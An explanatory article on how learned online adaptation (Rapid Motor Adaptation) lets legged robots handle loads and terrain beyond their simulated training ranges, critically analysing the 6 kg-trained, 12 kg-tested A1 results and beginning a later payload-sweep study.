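# How far learned online adaptation in legged robots extends beyond its training ranges

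## How a walking robot adapts online, and what counts as outside its training range

Since the late 2010s, engineers have increasingly trained the controllers of legged robots in physics simulators instead of programming them by hand. The trained controller is a neural network, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Outside the simulator, the robot meets loads, floors and worn parts that nobody has measured. Learned online adaptation is one way to deal with them. A second network estimates the current conditions from the robot's most recent motion, and the policy adjusts its commands to suit the estimate.

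Robots that adapt this way have walked over sand, oil and construction debris. Judging what else they can handle requires comparing each test with the conditions simulated during training, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

### Training in simulation

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the simulator computes what happens and returns a numerical reward (for forward speed, say, minus penalties for jerky or wasteful motion), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot made by Unitree, over 1.2 billion simulated steps. At the A1's rate of 100 commands a second, that is about 139 days of continuous walking. A desktop computer with one graphics processor completed the training in roughly 24 hours.

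The commands are usually joint positions, and a simple controller at each joint turns them into torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(a-\theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here $a$ is the commanded angle, $\theta$ the actual angle, $\dot\theta$ its rate of change, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are two gains. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that the joint never reaches the commanded position during the motion. When the robot stands still, the torque that holds it up exists only because $\theta$ falls short of $a$. A leg controlled this way therefore acts much like a spring. It gives under load, and the policy can compensate only by commanding a position further out.

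No simulator matches the real machine exactly. Ha and colleagues mention motors that behave differently as they heat up, irregular communication delays, and soft feet that the simulator models as rigid. The standard remedy is domain randomization. During training, the simulator draws quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength at random from set intervals, and the policy has to work under all of them. Each quantity's interval is its training range. *BarlowWalk* (2025), a typical recent case, samples the centre of mass, motor power and ground friction uniformly from preset ranges and applies random forces to the torso in simulation.

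The reasoning behind this is a coverage argument. Ha and colleagues argue that if the policy works in enough different simulated worlds, the real one will hopefully be among them. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that the situations in their method's training should encompass what the robot will meet. Neither argument applies to a robot in conditions outside its training range. It may still walk there, but showing that it can requires separate evidence.

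Randomization also tends to make a policy cautious, because a policy with no information about the current load or floor has to use one way of walking that works for all of them. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes two approaches to this problem. Some researchers accept the compromise and make the policy robust, while others let it identify the environment and adapt.

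### Two training phases, then fixed weights

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the method of Kumar and colleagues, takes the second way, and most of the later work either builds on it or compares itself with it. Its first phase exploits the fact that a simulator has access to everything. At each moment $t$ the true physical values form a vector $e_t$ of 17 numbers: the extra mass and its position (3), the strength of each motor (12), the friction and the local terrain height. These are the privileged parameters, so called because the real robot has no access to them. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses them into a vector $z_t$ of 8 numbers, the latent (Kumar and colleagues call it the extrinsics vector), and the base policy $\pi$ receives it along with the robot's state $x_t$ and the previous action:

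$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,z_t)$$

The state has 30 entries, for joint positions and speeds, body tilt and foot contacts, and the action is a target position for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains $\mu$ and $\pi$ together. The 8 numbers come to encode whatever information about the mass, friction and so on helps the policy earn reward, without anyone specifying their meanings.

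On the real robot $e_t$ is unknown, so $\mu$ is useless there. The second phase trains a replacement, the adaptation module $\phi$, which estimates the latent from the last $k$ states and actions:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-k:t-1},\,a_{t-k:t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2$$

With $k=50$, the module's input covers half a second of motion. That can be enough because the load and the ground affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded movement. This phase is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator can supply both the history and the correct $z_t$.

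A robot given the true latent walks well, so a module trained only on histories from that robot would have no examples of stumbling. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the untrained module control the simulated robot from the start. They paired the resulting histories with the true latents, updated the module, and repeated this for 1,000 rounds. As a result, the training data include robots that sag and trip because the module's estimate was wrong.

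After training, the weights in both networks stay fixed. On the real A1, the module recomputes $\hat z$ about ten times a second, and the policy issues commands a hundred times a second using the latest value. Online adaptation in this sense means re-estimating an input. If someone puts a sack on the robot's back, the eight numbers in $\hat z$ change, and $\pi$ responds to them with a mapping it learned in simulation. Even under an unfamiliar load, the robot's response is determined by what the two networks learned before training ended. Policies with a longer memory use more history but work on the same principle. "Adaptation" can also mean retraining the policy's weights for a new condition, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Domain Randomization* after collecting about 30 minutes of data from the robot in that condition.

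### Inside the range, outside it, and in between

A test is interpolation if all the physical parameters fall within the ranges covered in training, and extrapolation otherwise. Packer and colleagues built a benchmark around this distinction. In one of its tasks, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah trains with a torso density between 750 and 1,250. The "extreme" version draws the density from 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500, with similar outer bands for motor power and joint friction. Averaged over six tasks, a standard learning algorithm (PPO, with a plain feedforward network) succeeded in 70.6% of interpolation episodes and scored 48.4% on extrapolation. The extrapolation score pools three pairings of training and test conditions, two of which had no variation in training, so it is a harsh measure of what randomized training achieves. The results for individual tasks are more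 informative, and they show that the difficulty of extrapolation varies. On the one-legged Hopper, the same algorithm fell from 39.7% to 10.4%, while on the pole-balancing task CartPole, another standard algorithm fell only from 100% to 93.6%.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation geometrically, as a new point falling within the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex region containing all of them). They argue that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. RMA's module takes in 50 steps of 42 numbers each, or 2,100 in all, so by that definition practically every half-second of walking would be extrapolation, even on the simulator's floor. The term would then not distinguish familiar conditions from new ones. It is more useful to apply both terms to the physical parameters,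 because there are few of them and authors publish their ranges.

Extrapolation comes in three kinds. The simplest is taking a trained quantity beyond its range, such as a heavier load or a steeper slope. For example, *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) tests "controlled extrapolation" by raising the upper limit of every terrain parameter by 20%, and success stays high on most terrains. These tests are harder than the training conditions, but they go only slightly beyond the training range and use familiar types of terrain.

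Another kind is a combination of values that training covered separately but never together. In an example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The survey's term for a test with both at 0.5 is "combinatorial interpolation", because each value occurred in training. For a robot, this still belongs with extrapolation, because the policy never practised on slippery ground in low gravity, and practising with each alone may not make it competent at both together.

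Drawing each quantity independently from its range is supposed to prevent gaps in training coverage, since every combination can then occur. But with many quantities, some combinations never will. If the twelve motor strengths in RMA's training vary independently, the chance that all twelve land in the weakest tenth of their range is one in a trillion per draw. With a redraw probability of 0.004 per step, the whole training run contained about 5 million draws. If a failing battery weakened all twelve motors that much, the robot would be within its training ranges but facing a combination that in practice never came up in training.

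The last kind is a physical effect that the simulator does not model at all, and soft ground is the standard example. Most simulators use rigid contact because, as Ha and colleagues explain, deformable terrain often requires too much computation. Such a simulator has no parameter for how a foot sinks into sand, so it has no training range that sand could fall outside.

Yet robots trained on rigid ground do cross sand. One likely reason is indirect coverage, where an untrained condition affects the robot much as some trained conditions do. A formulation by Dai and colleagues helps make this precise. It treats training as a family of dynamics $T_\xi$, one for each sampled set of parameters $\xi$, where $T_\xi$ gives the next state for any state and action. The real robot has dynamics $T^t$, which may lie inside or outside the family. Indirect coverage means that $T^t$ is close to some $T_\xi$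 even though the condition that produces $T^t$ is missing from $\xi$ or has a value outside the training range. The two need to be close only in the states the robot passes through.

Some parameters have identical effects on anything the robot can measure, and Kumar and colleagues rely on this when they estimate a latent instead of the parameters themselves. A steady downward push of 49 N on the back of a standing robot is indistinguishable from a 5 kg load. A 12 kg robot whose motors deliver 90% of the commanded torque stands about as low as one with full-strength motors carrying an extra 1.3 kg. This resemblance is only partial, because a load also adds inertia once the robot moves and weak motors do not. Random pushes on the torso, like those *BarlowWalk* applies, can also stand in for many disturbances that nobody modelled. Success on an effect "never seen in training" is therefore weak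 evidence of extrapolation until someone has checked which trained conditions the effect resembles.

How well a robot copes outside its training range depends as much on the direction of the change as on its size. A foot holds as long as the sideways force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. For example, if a robot's gait needs a coefficient of 0.4 and it trained on floors between 0.5 and 1, a floor at 3 makes no difference, even though it is far outside the range, because the foot was not slipping anyway. But the robot slips on a floor at 0.3, which is much nearer the range. Similarly, a lighter load is usually easier than a heavier one. When a study widens its ranges at both ends and reports a single average, results from the easier side can account for much of the score.

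### Why the training loss guarantees nothing outside the range

The adaptation module's loss is an average over the conditions that the simulator draws. A load outside the range has probability zero in that average. Take two modules that agree on every history arising in training and disagree wildly on the histories that a 12 kg load would produce: their losses are equal, and training has no ground for preferring one to the other. (Indirect coverage escapes this argument, because there the history itself is familiar.)

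The target latent $z=\mu(e)$ has the same problem, because the encoder $\mu$ was never trained on values of $e$ outside the range. An adaptation module could reproduce $\mu$'s output perfectly at 12 kg and still give the policy a meaningless vector. The policy's response to that vector is also untested. All three networks therefore have to extrapolate sensibly, or at least in compatible ways.

How a neural network behaves outside its training range depends on its architecture and training algorithm, and theoretical work gives two rather different accounts. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies plain feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Along any line leading away from the origin, the output of such a network quickly becomes linear outside the training data; in the paper's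 experiments, a linear fit explained over 99% of the variation. The network therefore extrapolates correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data extend in enough directions, but it extrapolates incorrectly for squares, square roots and cosines. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks under idealized training, though the experiments found the same pattern in deeper networks.

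Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that when networks with high-dimensional input received images and text further from the training data, their outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best single guess that ignores the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average of the training targets. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

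The type of unit also affects how a network behaves outside its training interval. According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), ReLU networks diverge there, whereas networks of tanh units, whose output levels off, tend to a constant. But a network doesn't always level off where its units do. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged on both sides, although a GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, levels off on one.

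None of these experiments involved a robot, where an adaptation module works in a loop in which its estimate changes the gait, and the gait changes its next input. Whether a given module keeps tracking a growing load or stalls near the top of its range has to be measured. Another way to extend adaptation beyond the training data is to add an assumption about how the dynamics change. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) treats the dynamics as approximately linear around a trained condition and generates artificial experience for nearby conditions. This works where dynamics and reward vary smoothly with the parameters, because that smoothness justifies extrapolating from the trained condition.

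The survey of zero-shot generalisation states that there is "no reason to expect" a standard policy to behave correctly at entirely unseen values, and lists online adaptation among the things that might help. That help is limited for RMA and related methods, because the adaptation module is trained on the same ranges as the walking policy.

### Three sources of failure

An adaptive robot can fail outside its training range for three reasons. The adaptation module may misjudge the condition, and the performance lost that way is the estimation gap. The policy may act badly even when it receives the true condition, which is the response gap. Or the task may exceed a physical limit, meaning that the robot's motors, joints or grip cannot support it under any policy.

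In simulation, researchers can separate the first two with an oracle policy, which receives the true parameters instead of estimates (Kumar and colleagues call theirs the Expert). The difference in performance between the oracle and the adaptive policy is the estimation gap. If the oracle also fails, a better estimator of the same latent would not have helped, and either the response or the hardware is at fault. Researchers can rule out the hardware if another policy manages the task on the same robot. In a study by Dai and colleagues, one narrowly trained policy collapsed under a 15 kg load, but a policy retrained for that load carried it on the same robot. The motors were therefore strong enough, although Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of torque. In the same study, a comparison method that fits the physical parameters to recorded motion misestimated the friction coefficient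 as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained on the fitted value failed.

Measuring what adaptation contributes requires a no-adaptation baseline, a comparison policy that receives no estimate of the current condition. One version is a separate policy trained under domain randomization without any latent. The other is the adaptive robot's own base policy with the adaptation module switched off. Comparing against the second version overstates adaptation's benefit, because that policy trained with an informative latent at every step and has lost an input it depends on. Kumar and colleagues ran both comparisons in simulation but only the second on the real robot.

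### An illustration: a load on a spring

A toy model shows how these causes look from the outside. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no actual robot. A body rests on a vertical spring of stiffness $k = 6{,}000$ N/m, which stands for the legs under position control. Someone adds a load of mass $m$. The controller can raise its target height by $u$, and the body then settles a distance $s$, the remaining sag, below the height it had before. The spring's extra compression is $u+s$, so the forces balance when

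$$mg = k\,(u+s)$$

Given an estimate $\hat m$ of the load, the right correction is $u=\hat m g/k$, which leaves a sag of $s=(m-\hat m)\,g/k$. The estimator was trained on loads between 0 and 6 kg and is exact within that range. Now suppose the load is 12 kg, which is outside it.

| Controller, with a 12 kg load | Estimated load | Raised target $u$ | Remaining sag $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 0 mm | 19.6 mm |
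| Estimator continues linearly | 12 kg | 19.6 mm | 0 mm |
| Estimator stops at 6 kg | 6 kg | 9.8 mm | 9.8 mm |
| Estimator falls back to the training average | 3 kg | 4.9 mm | 14.7 mm |
| Exact estimate, but $u$ never exceeds its trained maximum | 12 kg | 9.8 mm | 9.8 mm |

All four adaptive controllers had zero error in training. At 12 kg, their results covered most of the range between perfect compensation and none. The linear controller succeeds because the load is a linear function of the compression here, the case Xu and colleagues found favourable. A real leg's leverage changes as the knee bends, so a linear controller would fit it less well.

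A controller can outperform the unadapted baseline beyond its training range even when its load estimate has stopped following the load. The estimator that stops at 6 kg halves the sag at 12 kg, twice the trained load, so a test that compared it only with the unadapted controller would record a clear benefit from adaptation outside the range. But the controller is still applying its 6 kg correction, which would remove only a quarter of the sag at 24 kg.

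In the last row, the body sags by the same amount even though the mass estimate is correct, because the response has reached its limit. Watching the body would not distinguish this case from the capped estimator, but supplying the true mass would, since it removes the sag only when the estimator is capped.

Indirect coverage appears if the spring weakens, which never happened in training. If the stiffness drops to 4,000 N/m, a 4 kg load compresses the spring by 9.8 mm, exactly as much as a 6 kg load compresses the original spring. The estimator therefore outputs 6 kg, and the controller raises the target by 9.8 mm, which eliminates the sag even though the estimate is 50% too high. A 6 kg load on the weakened spring produces the same compression as a 9 kg load on the original, which puts the estimator outside its training range even though the load is still within it.

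Finally, suppose the legs can supply at most 100 N of extra force, which is enough to hold a 10.2 kg load. A 12 kg load needs 117.7 N. Under any load above 10.2 kg, the body sinks regardless of the estimate, because raising the target can't increase the force past the legs' limit.

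## A robot trained with loads up to 6 kg and tested with 12 kg

The claim that learned adaptation carries a walking robot beyond its training conditions comes largely from the RMA study, which Kumar and colleagues presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2021. In simulation, their A1 trained with loads of up to 6 kg. The real A1 then walked with 12 kg on its back, as much as the robot weighs. Facebook AI announced the 12 kg result to the public in *AI now enables robots to adapt rapidly to changing real world conditions* (2021) without mentioning the 6 kg limit, and added that a robot with RMA can adjust to situations its programmers never considered.

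The 12 kg result comes from a few hardware trials. The study's main simulation test has thousands of episodes and an oracle policy for comparison, but its loads only go up to 7 kg.

### How far the simulation test leaves the training ranges

Kumar and colleagues published the training and test ranges side by side. The last column below is calculated from those ranges, assuming the simulator draws each value uniformly from its range.

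| Quantity | Training range | Test range | Test draws outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 | 25.3% (25.2% above, under 0.2% below) |
| Position gain $k_p$ | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 | 50% (half at each end) |
| Damping gain $k_d$ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 33.3% (half at each end) |
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 | 14.3% (all above) |
| Centre of mass | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 16.7% (half at each end) |
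| Motor strength (1 = nominal) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 | 41.2% (35.3% above, 5.9% below) |
| Chance of a redraw per step | 0.004 | 0.01 | |

The original table gives the centre of mass in centimetres, almost certainly by mistake, since training would then have shifted it by at most 1.5 mm on a robot 35 cm tall. The supplement does not make the unit clear. However, *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), by the same group using the same robot and simulator, lists the same ±0.15 in metres. Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Rapid Adaptation for Robot Control* (2023), keeps centimetres in the RMA chapter but uses metres in the two walking chapters after it. If the unit is metres, the test shifts the centre of mass by up to 3 cm more than training did. The choice of unit does not affect the percentages.

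If the six physical quantities also vary independently, the share of test conditions that lie wholly inside the training ranges is the product of the six inside shares:

$$0.747\times0.500\times0.667\times0.857\times0.833\times0.588\approx0.105$$

About nine in ten test conditions therefore fall outside the training range in at least one of the six quantities, and the average condition falls outside in 1.8 of them. This counts motor strength as a single value shared by all the motors. RMA's privileged vector has a separate entry for each of the twelve motors, and if the simulator draws these values separately, the share of test conditions within all the training ranges drops to about 0.03%.

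The test is less severe than those figures suggest, because most of the overshoots are small. The heaviest test load brings the robot's total weight to 19 kg, compared with 18 kg in training. Many of the out-of-range values also make the robot's task easier. More than 99% of the out-of-range friction coefficients are on the high-grip side, between 4.5 and 6, whereas rubber on concrete has a coefficient of about 1. Six in seven of the out-of-range motor strengths are above the training range. Only about a third of all test conditions are outside the training ranges in a way that is plainly harder, with a heavier or more off-centre load, a more slippery floor or weaker motors.

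The position gain is outside its training range more often than any other parameter, but training probably covered many of the out-of-range values indirectly. If motor strength simply multiplies the torque, a joint with a gain of 45 and a full-strength motor responds to a position error exactly as a joint with a gain of 50 and a motor at 90% strength, a combination that training covered. Effective stiffness (gain times strength) ranged from 45 to 66 in training, which includes every test value of $k_p$ at nominal strength.

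The test is also harder than training because conditions change more often. Each set of conditions lasts 100 steps (one second) on average, compared with 250 in training. RMA's adaptation module estimates the current conditions from the last 50 steps. If the simulator redraws everything at once, there is about a 40% chance at any moment of the test that this window contains a change, compared with 18% in training. The estimate then relies partly on data from earlier conditions. A full episode of 1,000 steps has about ten redraws, so practically every full-length episode includes conditions outside the training ranges, and about 70% also include some time within them.

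### What the success rates measure

Kumar and colleagues ran six policies through this test, each with three random initializations and 1,000 episodes per initialization.

| Policy | What it receives about the current condition | Success | Time before a fall (share of episode) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | latent computed from the true values | 76.2% | 0.86 | 1.35 m |
| RMA | latent estimated from recent motion | 73.5% | 0.85 | 1.34 m |
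| Robust | nothing, and it trained without a latent | 62.4% | 0.80 | 1.13 m |
| SysID | direct estimates of the physical values | 56.5% | 0.74 | 1.17 m |
| RMA without adaptation | nothing, although it trained with a latent | 52.1% | 0.75 | 1.15 m |
| AWR | latent fitted to trial runs in the test environment | 41.7% | 0.65 | 0.95 m |

RMA outperforms the robust policy by 11.1 points, which is the fairest measure of what adaptation adds. Its lead over its own base policy with the adaptation module switched off is 21.4 points, but that policy is 10.3 points worse than the robust one. Almost half of the larger lead therefore comes from the missing input.

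A policy that estimates the condition can still do worse than one that ignores it. SysID (system identification), which estimates the 17 privileged parameters themselves instead of the latent, scored below the robust policy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the parameters explicitly is difficult and unnecessary. AWR (advantage-weighted regression) did worst, but the test put it at a disadvantage because it needs 40,000 control steps of experience, or nearly seven minutes, and the conditions change every second.

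RMA's estimation gap, the difference between it and the Expert, is 2.7 points. With 3,000 episodes per policy, chance alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.1 points. Variation between the three initializations, which the table omits, could increase the standard error. The gap is still small, since RMA closed 80% of the distance between the robust policy and the Expert.

Kumar and colleagues describe the Expert as an upper bound on RMA, which is reasonable inside the training ranges, where the policy was trained with exactly the latents the Expert receives. For a 7 kg load, however, the encoder is extrapolating too. A small gap between RMA and the Expert then shows only that the module's estimate served the policy about as well as the encoder's output did. Both could be poor, so the gap doesn't show that the module estimates well outside its range. The Expert also gets no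 information about $k_p$ and $k_d$, because the privileged vector doesn't contain them.

*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), a follow-up on the two-legged robot Cassie, reports that RMA stayed stable in a simulator down to a friction coefficient of 0.2, which is below the training range, while a conventional model-based controller needed at least 0.3. In a second simulator, though, RMA performed much worse than a version with privileged information. The paper's explanation is that no module could estimate the whole latent from Cassie's joint and body sensors, because those sensors don't capture all of it.

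The Expert failed in 23.8% of episodes, nearly nine times the estimation gap. Those failures combine the response gap with physical limits, and the test can't separate the two. Some of the conditions may be impossible. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.04, a foot slides on any slope steeper than 2.3 degrees, and the simulated terrain is uneven everywhere. A strict definition of falling may also account for some failures. In training, the simulator ended an episode as soon as the body sank below 28 cm, rolled more than 23 degrees or pitched more than 11 degrees. If the test kept that rule, a deep sag counted as a fall.

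The most important thing missing from the test is a control inside the training ranges. RMA failed in 26.5% of episodes, but the study doesn't include the same policy's success rate within those ranges when conditions change equally fast, so we can't tell how many of the failures came from leaving them. If that rate were 95%, leaving the ranges would explain most of the failures, whereas if it were 75%, it would explain few.

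Kumar and colleagues come closer in the supplement, where they varied one quantity at a time and kept the others within their training ranges. They raised the payload to 15 kg, lowered the friction to 0.0125 (a quarter of the training minimum) and increased the terrain's height scale to 0.40, from the 0.27 used throughout training. These sweeps go much further than the main test, and toward harder conditions. But the results appear only as curves, over 100 trials per setting for each of three policies, with a summary saying that RMA did best and came closest to the Expert. Studies from 2026 that re-implemented RMA raised the payload far above the trained maximum and compared narrow with wide training ranges.

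The thesis does have one study with the missing control, although the robot in it is a four-fingered hand that rotates objects. Kumar scored the same policies in simulation inside and outside their training distribution:

| Policy for the hand | Rotation reward, inside | Rotation reward, outside | Time before a drop, inside | Time before a drop, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 234 | 165 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
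| RMA | 222 | 161 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Robust | 176 | 141 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The Expert lost 29% of its rotation reward outside the training distribution and RMA lost 28%, so better estimates of the latent would have prevented very little of the loss. RMA's lead over the robust policy in rotation reward shrank from 46 to 20, but its lead in the time before the hand dropped the object grew from 0.01 to 0.05 of an episode. Walking may behave differently, but in this example we learn much more by comparing scores inside and outside the training range than from an out-of-range score alone.

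### Loads on the real robot

The real A1 had to walk 3 m with 0, 5, 8 or 12 kg on its back. Only the first two loads lie within the training range. Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with a version that had its adaptation switched off and with the controller that Unitree ships with the robot, which plans the forces at the feet from a physical model. Each controller got five trials per setup, but only two if it failed drastically, to avoid damaging the robot. For the same reason, they did not run the robust policy on the real robot.

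Unitree's controller handled more than its advertised 5 kg, but its performance began to degrade at 8 kg. The body sagged, and with more weight the robot eventually fell. RMA maintained the robot's height and carried up to 12 kg with what Kumar and colleagues call a high success rate. They give no percentage, and any figure based on five trials would be imprecise. With adaptation switched off, RMA mostly kept the robot on its feet even under heavy loads, but the robot stopped moving forward above 8 kg.

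This base policy could keep the robot upright under an untrained load without knowing about the load, but it needed the adaptation module to make progress. Motor torque was not the obstacle, since the robot walked with 12 kg on the same motors when the module was on. However, the switched-off version is the weaker of the two no-adaptation baselines, by 10.3 points in the simulation test. A policy trained from the start without a latent might have carried 12 kg some or all of the way, and the hardware results don't settle whether it would.

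How big a step is it from 6 kg to 12? The load doubles, but the legs carry the robot as well, so the total weight goes from 18 kg to 24, an increase of a third. For the adaptation module the step may be smaller still. It infers the load mainly from how far each joint falls short of its commanded angle. In a robot standing still in a given posture, that shortfall grows with the total weight and shrinks with the stiffness of the joint:

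$$a-\theta\;\propto\;\frac{12+m}{s\,k_p}$$

Here $m$ is the load in kilograms and $s$ is the motor strength, again a multiplier on torque. The real A1 ran with $k_p=55$, so a 12 kg load gives $24/55=0.436$, assuming full-strength motors. The largest value within the training ranges is $18/(0.9\times50)=0.40$, from a 6 kg load with the lowest gain and the weakest motors. The 12 kg test exceeds this by 9%. If the twelve motors vary separately, they are almost never all weak at once, so $18/50=0.36$ is a better estimate of the training maximum. The 12 kg load exceeds that estimate by 21%, while the 8 kg load, at $20/55=0.364$, about equals it.

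So an 8 kg load, although outside the training payload range, may have been much like conditions the robot had trained in. A 12 kg load still exceeds the training conditions by between a tenth and a third, depending on the measure. The calculation covers only a robot at rest. When the robot moves, it must also accelerate the extra mass, and the softer gain doesn't reproduce that effect.

Kumar and colleagues recorded the latent during one load experiment, in which they threw a 5 kg sack onto the robot's back in the middle of a run. The body dipped and then recovered its height. The two plotted components of $\hat z$ jumped when the sack landed and stayed at their new level, and the knee torque settled at a higher value. This is good evidence that the module detects a load and that the policy responds, but 5 kg is inside the training range. They published no such recording for 8 or 12 kg,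 so it is unclear whether the module's estimate kept rising with the load or stopped near its 6 kg value. As the spring example showed, the robot could have walked with 12 kg in either case, but the two cases would lead to very different predictions for 15 kg.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, the same group trained policies with an RMA module on loads of up to 0.5 kg, then tested them on the real A1 with twice that load, two half-litre bottles of water. The robot's walking and trotting gaits did not change. The researchers credit the module with compensating for the weight, but they report no run without it. Since 1 kg is only a twelfth of the robot's own weight, domain randomization alone could plausibly have been enough. They didn't test the fastest gait, a bouncing one, with the bottles on, because the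 extra weight would have kept the operator from picking the robot up in time.

### Foam, steps and oil

The other indoor setups were a raised piece of uneven foam, a memory foam mattress, a 6-degree incline, steps up of 6 and 8 cm, and a step down of 15 cm. Across these six, success rates in Kumar's thesis range from 60% to 100% for RMA, from 0% to 40% for RMA with adaptation switched off, and from 20% to 100% for Unitree's controller. Unitree's controller matched RMA's 100% in two setups. In those two, the robot without adaptation never fell but stalled upright, as it had under heavy loads, covering 60% of the distance in one and 25% in the other. It walked successfully on a plain wooden floor.

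Kumar and colleagues label all these setups out-of-distribution, but the label fits some better than others. The robot trained on rough fractal terrain that presumably included 6-degree slopes, so the incline is probably interpolation. The simulator's ground was rigid, so training included nothing like the foam or the mattress. The steps are in between, because the robot had practised on height differences but never on a sharp ledge.

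In the slippery-floor test, the robot walked across an oiled plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic. Using RMA, it crossed in 90% of the runs, which implies at least ten runs. In the run analysed, the feet began to slip after about two seconds, two components of the latent changed, and the robot regained roughly its old rhythm with slightly more torque at the knee. The latent kept its new value while the floor stayed slippery.

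This run shows the mechanism at work more clearly than any other in the study, but it is weak evidence of extrapolation because the study doesn't report the sheet's friction coefficient. The training range starts at 0.05, which is so slippery that a block slides once the slope passes 3 degrees. An oily plastic sheet may well grip better than that, which would put the test within the training range. With uniform draws, only 3.4% of the training floors had a coefficient below 0.2, but that is still more than 150,000 floors out of some five million draws. The study also gives no result on oil for the version with adaptation switched off or for any other policy, so the share of the 90% that is due to adaptation is unknown.

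### Outdoors

Outdoors, the robot ran the same policy without recalibration or further training. It walked on sand, mud and dirt without a failure and got through tall vegetation and a bush every time. At a construction site, it walked down a mud pile in every trial and crossed a cement pile and a pile of pebbles, where the ground sloped steeply to the side, in 80% of trials. It descended the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials. Training had included no stairs, vegetation or ground that sinks or shifts.

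No other controller ran outdoors, so these figures reflect the combined effect of the base policy, its training on rough terrain and the adaptation module. They don't show how much the module contributed. The indoor results suggest that its contribution was considerable, since the robot stalled on much milder obstacles with the module switched off, but that comparison has the same weakness here as under heavy loads.

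Kumar and colleagues report that larger disturbances sometimes made the robot fall, such as sudden drops on the way down stairs or several legs being blocked at once on rocky ground. The A1 had no camera in these experiments. Half a second of joint motion gives the adaptation module information about the steps the robot has already taken, but not about the drop in front of it unless the next step resembles the last. A better estimator using the same sensors would have the same limitation, and training on stairs would help only to the extent that stairs are regular. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose adding vision next and leave the adaptation module as it is.

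### New situations and covered ones

The researchers describe the scope of RMA in two ways that at first seem hard to reconcile. In UC Tech News' *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments*, Jitendra Malik, the study's principal investigator, says that the RMA policy assumes from the first day that its environment will be new. Kumar's thesis presents rapid adaptation as a route to generalization, meaning the ability to work in scenarios unlike those encountered before. But the paper, in speculating about why the method works, says that training should cover what the robot will encounter.

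The statements are consistent if "new" means new to the robot rather than outside the training ranges. A robot that carries 4 kg over wet concrete for the first time is in a new situation, even though the load, friction and other parameters may all be within those ranges. Most of the indoor results fit this reading, and so does the oily sheet if its friction coefficient was above 0.05. The 12 kg load does not, because the training loads only went up to 6 kg.

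Another speculation by Kumar and colleagues fits that case better: the latent need not be physically correct, as long as it leads to the right action. With a 12 kg load, a latent that represents "6 kg and soft joints" would describe the robot incorrectly but could still make the legs push hard enough to walk.

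## Payload sweeps far past the trained maximum

The load trials on the real A1 don't show how much of the 12 kg result came from adaptation, because Kumar and colleagues never loaded a robot running a policy trained without a latent. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in simulation. They trained a plain policy, a version of RMA and two other adaptive policies under identical conditions, then raised the load to nearly four times the trained maximum.

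### Five loads on five terrains

The robot is a Lite3, a four-legged robot from DeepRobotics that weighs 11.2 kg, half of it in the torso. All four policies trained only on flat ground, with the same rewards and speed commands. The simulator changed the torso's mass by −1 to +3 kg, drew friction coefficients between 0.1 and 1.25, and varied motor strength and joint gains by up to 20% either way.

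Yang and colleagues multiplied the torso's mass by 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, adding 0, 2.8, 5.6, 8.4 and 11.2 kg. The last three loads exceed the training range. The robot carried each load over flat ground, a smooth slope, a rough slope, stepping stones and wavy ground. Training used only flat ground, so just 2 of the 25 combinations of load and terrain fell within the training conditions. The researchers ran each policy 1,024 times per combination, and a run succeeded if the robot covered 10 m within 15 seconds (an average of at least 0.67 m/s) without falling.

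The policies differ in what they receive about the load. The plain policy gets the current joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and velocity, and its own previous action. The RMA version adds a latent estimated from the last 25 steps, or half a second, as in the original method. The third policy follows *RL2AC* (Lyu, Lang and colleagues, 2024), which adds a torque compensator to a policy that already estimates a latent. The fourth uses CARO, the method Yang and colleagues propose.

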